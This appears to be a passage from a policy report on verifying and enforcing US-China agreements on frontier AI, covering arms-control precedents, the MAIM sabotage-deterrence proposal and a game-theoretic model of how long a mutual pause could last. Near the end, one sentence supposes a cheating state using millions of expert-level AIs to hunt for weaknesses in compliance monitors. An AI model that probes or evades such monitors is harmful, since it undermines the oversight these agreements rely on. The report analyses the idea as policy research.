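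Researchers from both countries have started to work on these questions together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Roughly, the first relies on auditors, the second on commitments and reruns, and the third on monitored chips. They concede that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Finding arrangements that both countries could accept will take more research, testing, and work with officials and companies.

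Some Chinese experts are more confident about the technology. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks this works today only at limited scale and for computations that aren't very sensitive, and frontier models are among the most sensitive commercial uses of computing.

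The American think tank IFP recommended in August 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments could begin with a trial that puts no secrets at risk. A joint team could fill a small data center with ordinary chips and train a model on public data, while one group planted violations and another tried to find them. The governments could then use the measured detection rate in their negotiations.

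## Enforcement: lessons from arms control and the threat of retaliation

Inspectors who find a violation can report it, but no court or police force can make the United States or China stop. An agreement between them lasts only if each government expects to do worse by breaking it than by keeping it. Rival states have faced the same problem in arms control, with very different results.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What cheating paid | What happened |
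|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet strategic arms treaties, from 1972 | Long-range missiles and bombers, and later warheads | Satellites, later joined by inspections | Little, since the other side could still retaliate | Large cuts, but the last treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons, for all but five members | International inspectors | A nuclear deterrent, at the risk of sanctions or attack | Nine states have the bomb |
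| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | A weapon that rivals had given up, with little risk of exposure | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret program |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports and air measurements | Slightly cheaper production | Countries phased out about 99% of the chemicals |

### Strategic arms

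The 1972 agreements limited missile silos and submarines, which satellites could count. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, and added twelve types of inspection. New START, in force from 2011, cut the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the US State Department, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections under the treaty by early 2023.

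Cheating would have gained either side very little. A hundred hidden warheads would have added about 6% to an arsenal at the New START limit, and the other side could still have destroyed the cheat's cities. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the logic as a threshold. A surprise attack makes sense only if success is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here, π is the chance that the attack destroys the rival's weapons before it can use them, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of attacking. If I is 1, D is 100 and the attack has a 10% chance of working, success must be worth more than 910. If the chance is 90%, success must be worth more than about 12. A hundred extra warheads would barely have changed the attack's chance of working.

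Even a serious arms control violation left time to respond. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. The United States refused to conclude new strategic treaties while the radar stood. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down.

New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on their nuclear arsenals for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should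 have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

On November 19 Trump, Xi and Putin announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Trump said that when he asked China to stop building weapons, it asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 of its own.

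Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow worked while the two countries held nearly all the weapons and both wanted limits. Once China's arsenal grew, Washington had a reason to hold out for a deal that included China. An AI agreement between the United States and China could break down in the same way if a third country caught up.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016), found that the treaty's members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for the fact that states with little interest in such weapons were more willing to join.

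The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has failed to stop determined governments from pursuing nuclear weapons. Iraq ran a secret program while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions have badly hurt its economy, but it has kept its weapons.

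The Biological Weapons Convention had much weaker enforcement. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons work after signing, partly through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The program employed tens of thousands of people.

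In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the program had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed twenty years earlier.

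Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had no way to verify one another's compliance, and the Soviet Union, which cheated, had little to lose. Many states complied anyway because they saw little military use for biological weapons. The United States had given up its program in 1969, before the treaty existed. An unenforced ban can therefore restrain most states and still fail to restrain the one that matters most.

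### The ozone layer, and treaties that enforce themselves

The Montreal Protocol addressed an easier problem. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) cites an American government estimate that the treaty would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had acted alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. It therefore had good reason to cut its emissions whatever its rivals did.

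Barrett calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Such a treaty can still leave some countries outside. In the earlier table, for example, the American and Chinese armies each decide whether to test a model. Each country gets 2 if neither tests. A country that tests adds 2 to both countries' payoffs but subtracts 3 from its own. If both test, each gets 2 + 4 − 3 = 3.

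Suppose two countries sign a treaty that ends if either leaves. A country that openly quits gets a payoff of 2 instead of 3, so both stay. A country that cheats secretly still gets 4 until the other finds out, which is why the treaty needs verification.

If a third country stays out while the other two test, it gets 2 + 4 = 6. If it joins, it pays for its own tests and gets 2 + 6 − 3 = 5, so it stays out. The two members can't credibly threaten to stop testing in protest, because their own payoffs would fall from 3 to 2.

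A penalty for staying out or a reward for joining would make joining the better choice if it were worth more than 1. The Montreal Protocol used both. Members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the trade restrictions covered most of the market from the start. The restrictions were believable because they also protected members' industries and kept production from moving abroad. Every UN member eventually joined.

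Some manufacturers still cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other scientists traced 40% to 60% of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown. The violation lasted for years but delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

### Where AI differs

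**AI is commercial.** Nuclear missiles earn no revenue, so the superpowers saved money by agreeing to build fewer. Limiting frontier models deprives companies of revenue and hospitals of useful tools. The ozone treaty also restricted a commercial product, but chemical companies could sell substitutes. Nobody can yet sell the March model's customers an equally capable, safer substitute.

AI spreads as software, so a country that hides one copy of a model can run it on every suitable chip it owns. A country can't multiply hidden missiles this way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on the difficulty of making enriched uranium, whereas a model can be downloaded. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, although states can also use them for many permitted purposes.

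**AI improves quickly.** The Soviet Union took six years to admit that its radar broke the treaty. If a dispute over AI lasted as long, developers would release many generations of models before it ended.

**AI is useful in every domain.** Governments could ban biological weapons without giving up medicine, but they can't easily ban a military planning tool that runs on the same model as a diagnostic assistant. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in an arms control "dead zone" for this reason in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). NIPP, an American defense think tank, similarly objects to treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and limit.

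The ban on biological weapons is probably the closest parallel to AI, because a small, civilian-looking site could hide the work, and it is also the least encouraging. But nobody could train a frontier model in a small laboratory today, so a cap on very large training runs is considerably easier to enforce than that ban was.

### Chips, markets and shared benefits

Chip supply could work as both reward and penalty. A country that keeps the agreement can buy new chips, while one that breaks it is left with its old ones, which fall further behind each year. The threat is fairly believable because withholding chips directly slows the violator, much as the ozone trade ban kept production from moving abroad. But the threat weakens as China learns to make its own chips, and nobody could use it against the United States unless Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands took part.

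Broader trade sanctions would do more damage, but the threat to impose them is less credible. China trades so much that sanctions on it would also harm the countries imposing them, and it has already responded to chip controls by restricting exports of critical minerals. Sanctions seem better suited to keeping smaller countries in an agreement than to making the two largest powers comply with it.

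A shared benefit helps enforce an agreement only if the other members can take it back. If they give a country a model's weights when it signs, the country can break the agreement the next day and keep the model. Hosted access to the same model, or a yearly allowance of computing power, gives the country a reason to comply every year. Either arrangement also makes the country dependent on whoever runs the servers, so a buyer in Seoul who remembers the June shutdown of Fable 5 might want a guarantee of continued access.

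Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" that would use market access to reward compliance. Leading states and companies would agree on standards, such as verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware, that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies that met the standards could charge governments more and sell in markets closed to others. This gives companies a commercial reason to cooperate, which most arms control lacks. But the cartel could do little to restrain an army that runs a downloaded model on ordinary chips.

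### Sabotage instead of a treaty

States could also restrain each other without signing anything. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival use AI to gain permanent dominance. It would sabotage the rival's project first, and if each side expects this, neither will try. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It would work in four steps:

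1. **Observation.** Each state spies on the other's developers and watches its data centers.
2. **Threshold.** Each decides what it would treat as a bid for dominance. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI agents do AI research without people.
3. **Threat.** Each prepares ways to disrupt such a project and makes sure its rival knows.
4. **Response.** If the rival goes ahead, the state starts with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. It can then move up to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities.

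Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states build data centers away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. They also want states to discuss their thresholds regularly and to avoid hardening their projects so much that a rival panics. Inspections could later replace some of the spying.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction in name, but it threatens sabotage before a rival has attacked anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

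All of this assumes that superintelligence would bring dominance, which James Fearon doubts. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI won't give anyone a reliable way to disarm a nuclear rival, because the attacker couldn't test such a strike and the defender could use decoys and randomize its plans. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike could still attack first.

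### Would the threat work?

**Red lines.** Progress toward automated research is gradual, so a developer could approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also finds the proposal circular, because a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections but can't tell when to make the threat without them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a fully automated research fleet is a clear enough line, and that by most projections such a fleet would need months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

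That comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone recognizes an attack on a power grid as hostile, whereas AI research is ordinary business. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR, working inside the company, could estimate its research speed-up only within a wide range, and a foreign spy agency would probably know less.

A wrong guess could do great harm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a push toward superintelligence. Officials could also miss a real advance. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, and watching chips and data centers would have given little warning of better algorithms.

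Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If an attacker had an independent 90% chance of disabling each of a country's 20 large data centers, its chance of disabling all 20 would be only 12%.

Sabotage can cause a long delay without destroying all of a developer's computing power. If a tenth survived, a 90-day training run would take 900 days. But the best-known precedent, the Stuxnet computer worm, probably affected only 11% of the Iranian nuclear centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. Losing 11% of its chips would stretch a developer's 90-day run to only 101 days. In the war games MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never halted them, though MIRI admits that the sample is small.

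Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centers cost billions of dollars, give off too much heat to be buried easily and depend on a fragile supply chain. Protecting them would take time and money away from research. This argument is good for the next few years, but it weakens as better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

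A missile strike on an American data center would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Even a cyberattack could be dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide it would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and American leaders might expect this.

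The threat may also fail to deter a government that does believe it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that stops its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys. If sabotage works 80% of the time, a state that races still has a 20% chance of success, but it would have none if it stopped. To deter that state, the rival would have to threaten more than the program, which brings back the danger of war.

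Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which both sides watch each other with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposal, and that an agreed ladder of smaller steps makes a sudden war less likely. They also think a rival that must spend heavily on protection will move more slowly even if it refuses to stop.

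An AI race would be dangerous even without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects. But a published promise to attack under unclear conditions could add to the danger, particularly if both governments drew up plans to strike quickly. States have carried out this kind of sabotage against much weaker countries, but the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it was building its first atomic and hydrogen bombs. That history suggests that China and the United States would spy on and hack each other's AI projects but hesitate to do anything violent enough to stop them.

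### Other answers to a rival's deployment

Belfield lists three ways a state could respond to strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years.

| Response | What the state does | Precedent | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Lets the rival deploy | The US accepted the Soviet bomb | The rival deploys carelessly or uses its advantage |
| Agreement before deployment | Negotiates safety tests and permitted uses | Inspected nuclear arms treaties | A party breaks its promise |
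| Coercion | Uses sanctions, covert operations or the threat of force | Pressure on Iran's nuclear program | Escalation to war |

Belfield thinks an agreement may be the least bad choice but isn't sure that either side could make its promises believable. One possibility is a technical lock that both states would have to open before a large computing job could start, modeled on the devices that prevent one person from firing a nuclear weapon. Such a lock would prevent violations instead of punishing them, but it would work only on declared chips, and each country would have to accept that its rival could stop its large computing jobs.

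MAIM is a form of coercion, though Hendrycks and Khoja see it as a path to agreement. They argue that governments won't accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would give them one. The argument has some merit, since fear of nuclear war helped bring about the arms treaties. But those treaties came after both sides had weapons that could survive a first strike, which made it safer for each to wait rather than strike first.

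Mazarr would try to recreate that safety. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would protect its own infrastructure so that a rival's sudden advance was less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a similar proposal that includes ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Resilience makes acquiescence, from Belfield's list, less dangerous. It also needs no treaty, and much of it would help against criminals and accidents.

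Mazarr expects advanced AI to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would give a country time to adapt. But if a leader improved its AI very quickly, better passwords and spare data centers might not be enough. Resilience also conflicts with the other approaches, because Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden AI facilities, while MAIM depends on them staying visible and vulnerable. Hiding data centers could also make a later agreement harder for inspectors to verify.

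## How long a mutual pause could last: a worked model

An agreement to pause frontier AI could fail if it lasts too long, even when nobody cheats at first. Two countries that stop training stronger models may keep installing chips, and the more chips they have, the faster either could advance in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such a pause could hold.

The model's inputs are illustrative, and its payoffs to each country are assumptions not based on data. The number of months it produces therefore matters less than which assumptions change that number. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Getting from one to the other takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI. Many readers will think 75% is far too high.

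### One country pausing alone

Suppose the leading country pauses and the follower doesn't. The follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, for example by distilling the leader's models or using its published methods.

Say the follower is 60 units of capability behind and gains 10 units a month, so it lags by six months. It gets 2 of those units from its own research and 8 from the leader. Once the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer. When it has closed half the gap, it learns only 4 units a month. The time it needs to catch up is

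T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

- T* is the catch-up time in months.
- δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, here 8/60, or 13.3%.
- u is the follower's gain from learning divided by its gain from its own research when the leader halts, here 8/2 = 4.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The catch-up time is therefore ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months. Each month the gap shrinks by 2 units plus 13.3% of itself, which equals 13.3% of (gap + 15). So gap + 15 shrinks at a steady rate of 13.3% a month, and the follower catches up when it has fallen from 75 to 15, a fifth of its starting value. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would keep gaining 10 units a month and catch up in six months.

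The full model assumes the 12 months rather than deriving it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan fitted the model to a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up, which implies that the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, a share nobody has measured.

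A leader that slows instead of halting can stay ahead but lose most of its safety margin. If the leader advances by 4 units a month, the gap in the example settles at 15 units. The follower never overtakes it, but could catch up in about five months if the leader later halted.

### Domestic limits while a rival races

In this model, some rules that make the leader's own program safer raise the risk to the world. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe while the follower races at full speed.

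| The leader's rule | If the first country to finish ends the danger from both | If both programs run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80% | 99% |
| Use only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| A cap on catastrophe risk per month | 97% | 99% |
| 5% of compute for advancing capability, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| A 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The rule on older models and the monthly risk cap would both make the leader safer if it had no rival. But they slow the leader mainly toward the end, when models are most dangerous, so the follower catches up and two very dangerous programs run at the same time.

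The AI Futures Project prefers the risk cap because it slows development late, when extra time is most valuable for safety research. The project would also loosen the cap if China accelerated, but the simulated rule doesn't include that adjustment. In the last column, neither rule raises the risk. The harmful effect elsewhere in the table is a good reason to test a domestic limit against a racing rival, but not to reject these two rules.

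### Monitoring that both countries would pay for

A 12-month joint pause cuts the risk to 27%, compared with 29% if the leader pauses alone, but it can last longer. A 24-month joint pause cuts the risk to 7% if the first country to finish ends the danger, but only to 79% if both programs run to completion.

To see whether such a pause would hold, Gan gives each country four payoffs. A country values survival at 1 and full control of advanced AI at 4, and expects half that control unless one side breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

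| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out successfully | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the pause is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With monitoring, a country that catches its rival's violation in time can restart its own program. Restarting is worth 1.0 to that country and waiting is worth 0.6, so its threat to restart is believable.

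A government gains 0.7 if it gets away with a breakout and loses 1.5 if its rival catches it. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of being caught is 0.7/2.2, or 32%, so this is the minimum needed to deter cheating. At that level, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring this weak removes the expected gain from cheating, but it is poor protection against a government that misjudges the odds or values a breakout more highly.

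In the model, inspectors uncover a secret program at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they find nothing in a response window of w months is e^(−mw), and deterrence requires this to be at most 1.5/2.2. The monitoring needed is therefore

m = ln(2.2/1.5) / w

With a 12-month window, that is 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month. If a secret program went on indefinitely, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find it.

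Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5. A country would therefore accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The agreement can start, because 0.032 is below that limit. But even at the maximum rate, a breakout at the start would succeed 51% of the time. The countries would accept enough monitoring to cut that to 10% only if monitoring at a given rate lowered their payoffs by about 70% less. They might still race if each expected the other to cheat.

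### The clock

Deterrence requires more monitoring as the response window shortens. The required amount reaches the maximum worthwhile level when the window is 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Below that, the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's value to the countries.

The window shrinks because compute doubles every six months during the pause. A fourfold increase in compute only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's potential research speed doubles every year. In the example with 60 units, its own research would add 4 units a month after one year of pause and 8 after two. The formula then gives catch-up times of about 8.2 and 5.2 months. The full model gives similar results:

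| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0 to each country, so neither would still choose the agreement at month 24. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, even though neither country has cheated and the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

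The assumed growth in compute is reasonable. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. The other assumptions are easier to dispute, and changing several of them would move the date a long way.

| Change to the model | When the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | To month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | To month 31.8 |
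| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | To month 25.5 |
| A response takes two months to carry out | To month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | To month 10.9 |
| The leader's breakout also gets faster | To month 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The leader expects 55% of control in a race, not 50% | To month 10.8 |
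| The game uses the simulated catastrophe risks | From month 6.1 to 10.4 |

Halving the cost in effect lets the pause last the full 36 months, because a breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the scheduled restart. Matched safety research helps because it makes pausing safer, and so more valuable to both countries. Inspectors would have to check that research too.

### Assumptions that matter most

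The main result assumes that a breakout by the leader (a secret American-style program) always takes 12 months to become decisive, even as its compute grows. Letting both countries' breakouts speed up is more natural. If the leader's breakout becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as 12 months at the original full speed would have produced, the agreement holds only to month 12.4. This is probably a better central result than month 18.9.

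Rivals with equal compute have even less time. A follower that has the leader's compute but is six months behind in capability catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries are also equal in capability, either one takes the lead as soon as it cheats, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive.

In the game, a follower succeeds if it overtakes the paused leader. But in the simulation, when a follower breaks out at the start and meets no response for 36 months, the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6. The payoffs therefore make sense only if a temporary lead is valuable even without winning the race, perhaps because it lets the follower attack before the leader recovers. If only finishing first matters, the agreement is much less vulnerable to a follower's breakout than the main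 result suggests.

**The size of the danger.** The game's chances of catastrophe, 10% to 40%, are less extreme than the simulation's. In the simulation, a 36-month pause carries a 2.3% risk, and racing from the start instead carries 80%. With those figures, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart a race that would probably be catastrophic, so its threat to race is not credible until safety research has made a race survivable, which takes six months. A greater danger makes a pause more valuable, but it can also make the threat that protects the pause less credible.

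The model leaves out distrust by assuming that every finding is true, public and accepted by both sides. In practice, the two sides would argue even over real evidence, and the two-month delay in the table shows how much harm that could do. False alarms would be worse, because a government that restarted in response to one would end a pause that both sides were honoring. If inspectors raised a false alarm every five years on average, there would be a 26% chance of at least one in the first 18 months.

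**Secrets.** The model's cost of monitoring includes resources but not the harm from what inspectors learn. Coe and Vaynman consider that harm a main obstacle to arms control. If it raised the cost of monitoring by 75%, the agreement could never start. Money may be a smaller problem. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China agreement, put the initial verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars. In the model, even the minimum monitoring uses up 57% of the gain from cooperating, which seems high for equipment alone.

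**More than two countries.** A third country at the frontier would give each of the others a second rival to watch. If that doubled their monitoring costs without changing the gain from cooperating, it would rule out the agreement from the start. A shared inspectorate could avoid some of the duplication, but any two members could still break out together.

### Plan A and a cap on compute

Plan A tests whether a pause could last much longer than 19 months. In its scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. This five-year pause is more than three times as long as the main version of the model can support.

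Compute would grow more slowly by then. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organization, quotes figures from the plan that imply a doubling every one to three years from 2034 to 2040. Gan's formula for equal rivals shows how much this helps, if a breakout takes 12 months to become decisive at the start of the pause and monitoring costs stay the same:

| Compute doubles every | The agreement holds until |
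|---|---|
| 6 months | Month 12 |
| 1 year | Month 22 |
| 18 months | Month 31 |
| 3 years | Month 60 |
| Never | No limit from compute growth |

Only the slowest growth in that range would support the full five years, and even that may be optimistic. The model's assumption implies that ten times the compute makes AI progress about three times as fast, but the plan estimates about five times. With the plan's estimate, the last supportable month in the three-year row falls from 60 to 44.

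The initial 12-month window is also doubtful. Forethought estimates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033, before the pause begins. If the agreement then collapsed, AI progress that would once have taken a year could take about two weeks. With a two-week window and the same payoffs, monitoring would have to cost about one-fourteenth of what the model assumes.

The two-week figure applies to chips in declared data centers, where automatic monitors could check for violations every day. Secret data centers are harder to find, but AI development in them would be much slower. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, reports the plan's estimates that 98.5% of existing chips would be located and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A single time window for the whole country hides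 this difference. Plan A could work within the time limits if its monitors on declared chips were extremely reliable and its estimate of hidden chips was about right. Both conditions are demanding, especially if a cheater could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitors.

The plan also includes the threat of a harsher punishment than a renewed race. Each country would put its data centers where the other could destroy them. If being caught left a cheat with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, the detection needed would fall from 32% to 22%, and the critical window from 6.9 months to 4.4. The agreement could then last more than two years in the main version of the model. But the victim would have to carry out the threat knowing that the cheat would probably destroy the victim's data centers in return. Forethought doubts that leaders would accept such losses, particularly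 if they also had to destroy chip factories to keep the cheat from rebuilding.

Capping compute would address the cause of the problem. The Iran nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb, and *AI breakout time* (2026) suggests that an AI agreement could similarly set a minimum breakout time and limit chips to preserve it. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that a version of the plan that mainly limited compute could be easier to enforce.

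A cap on chips wouldn't stop AI capabilities from advancing if research on better methods continued. If methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a fixed stock of chips would become as useful as one that doubled about every eight months while methods stayed the same. Methods also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, which is why Plan A restricts methods and lets compute grow. Plan A also predicts that large models with readable reasoning would be safer than smaller models whose reasoning people can't follow.

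Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer but would start by limiting hardware, because governments could allow more chips later if verification worked. If governments instead let chips accumulate and verification failed, they would have to persuade the owners to destroy their chips.
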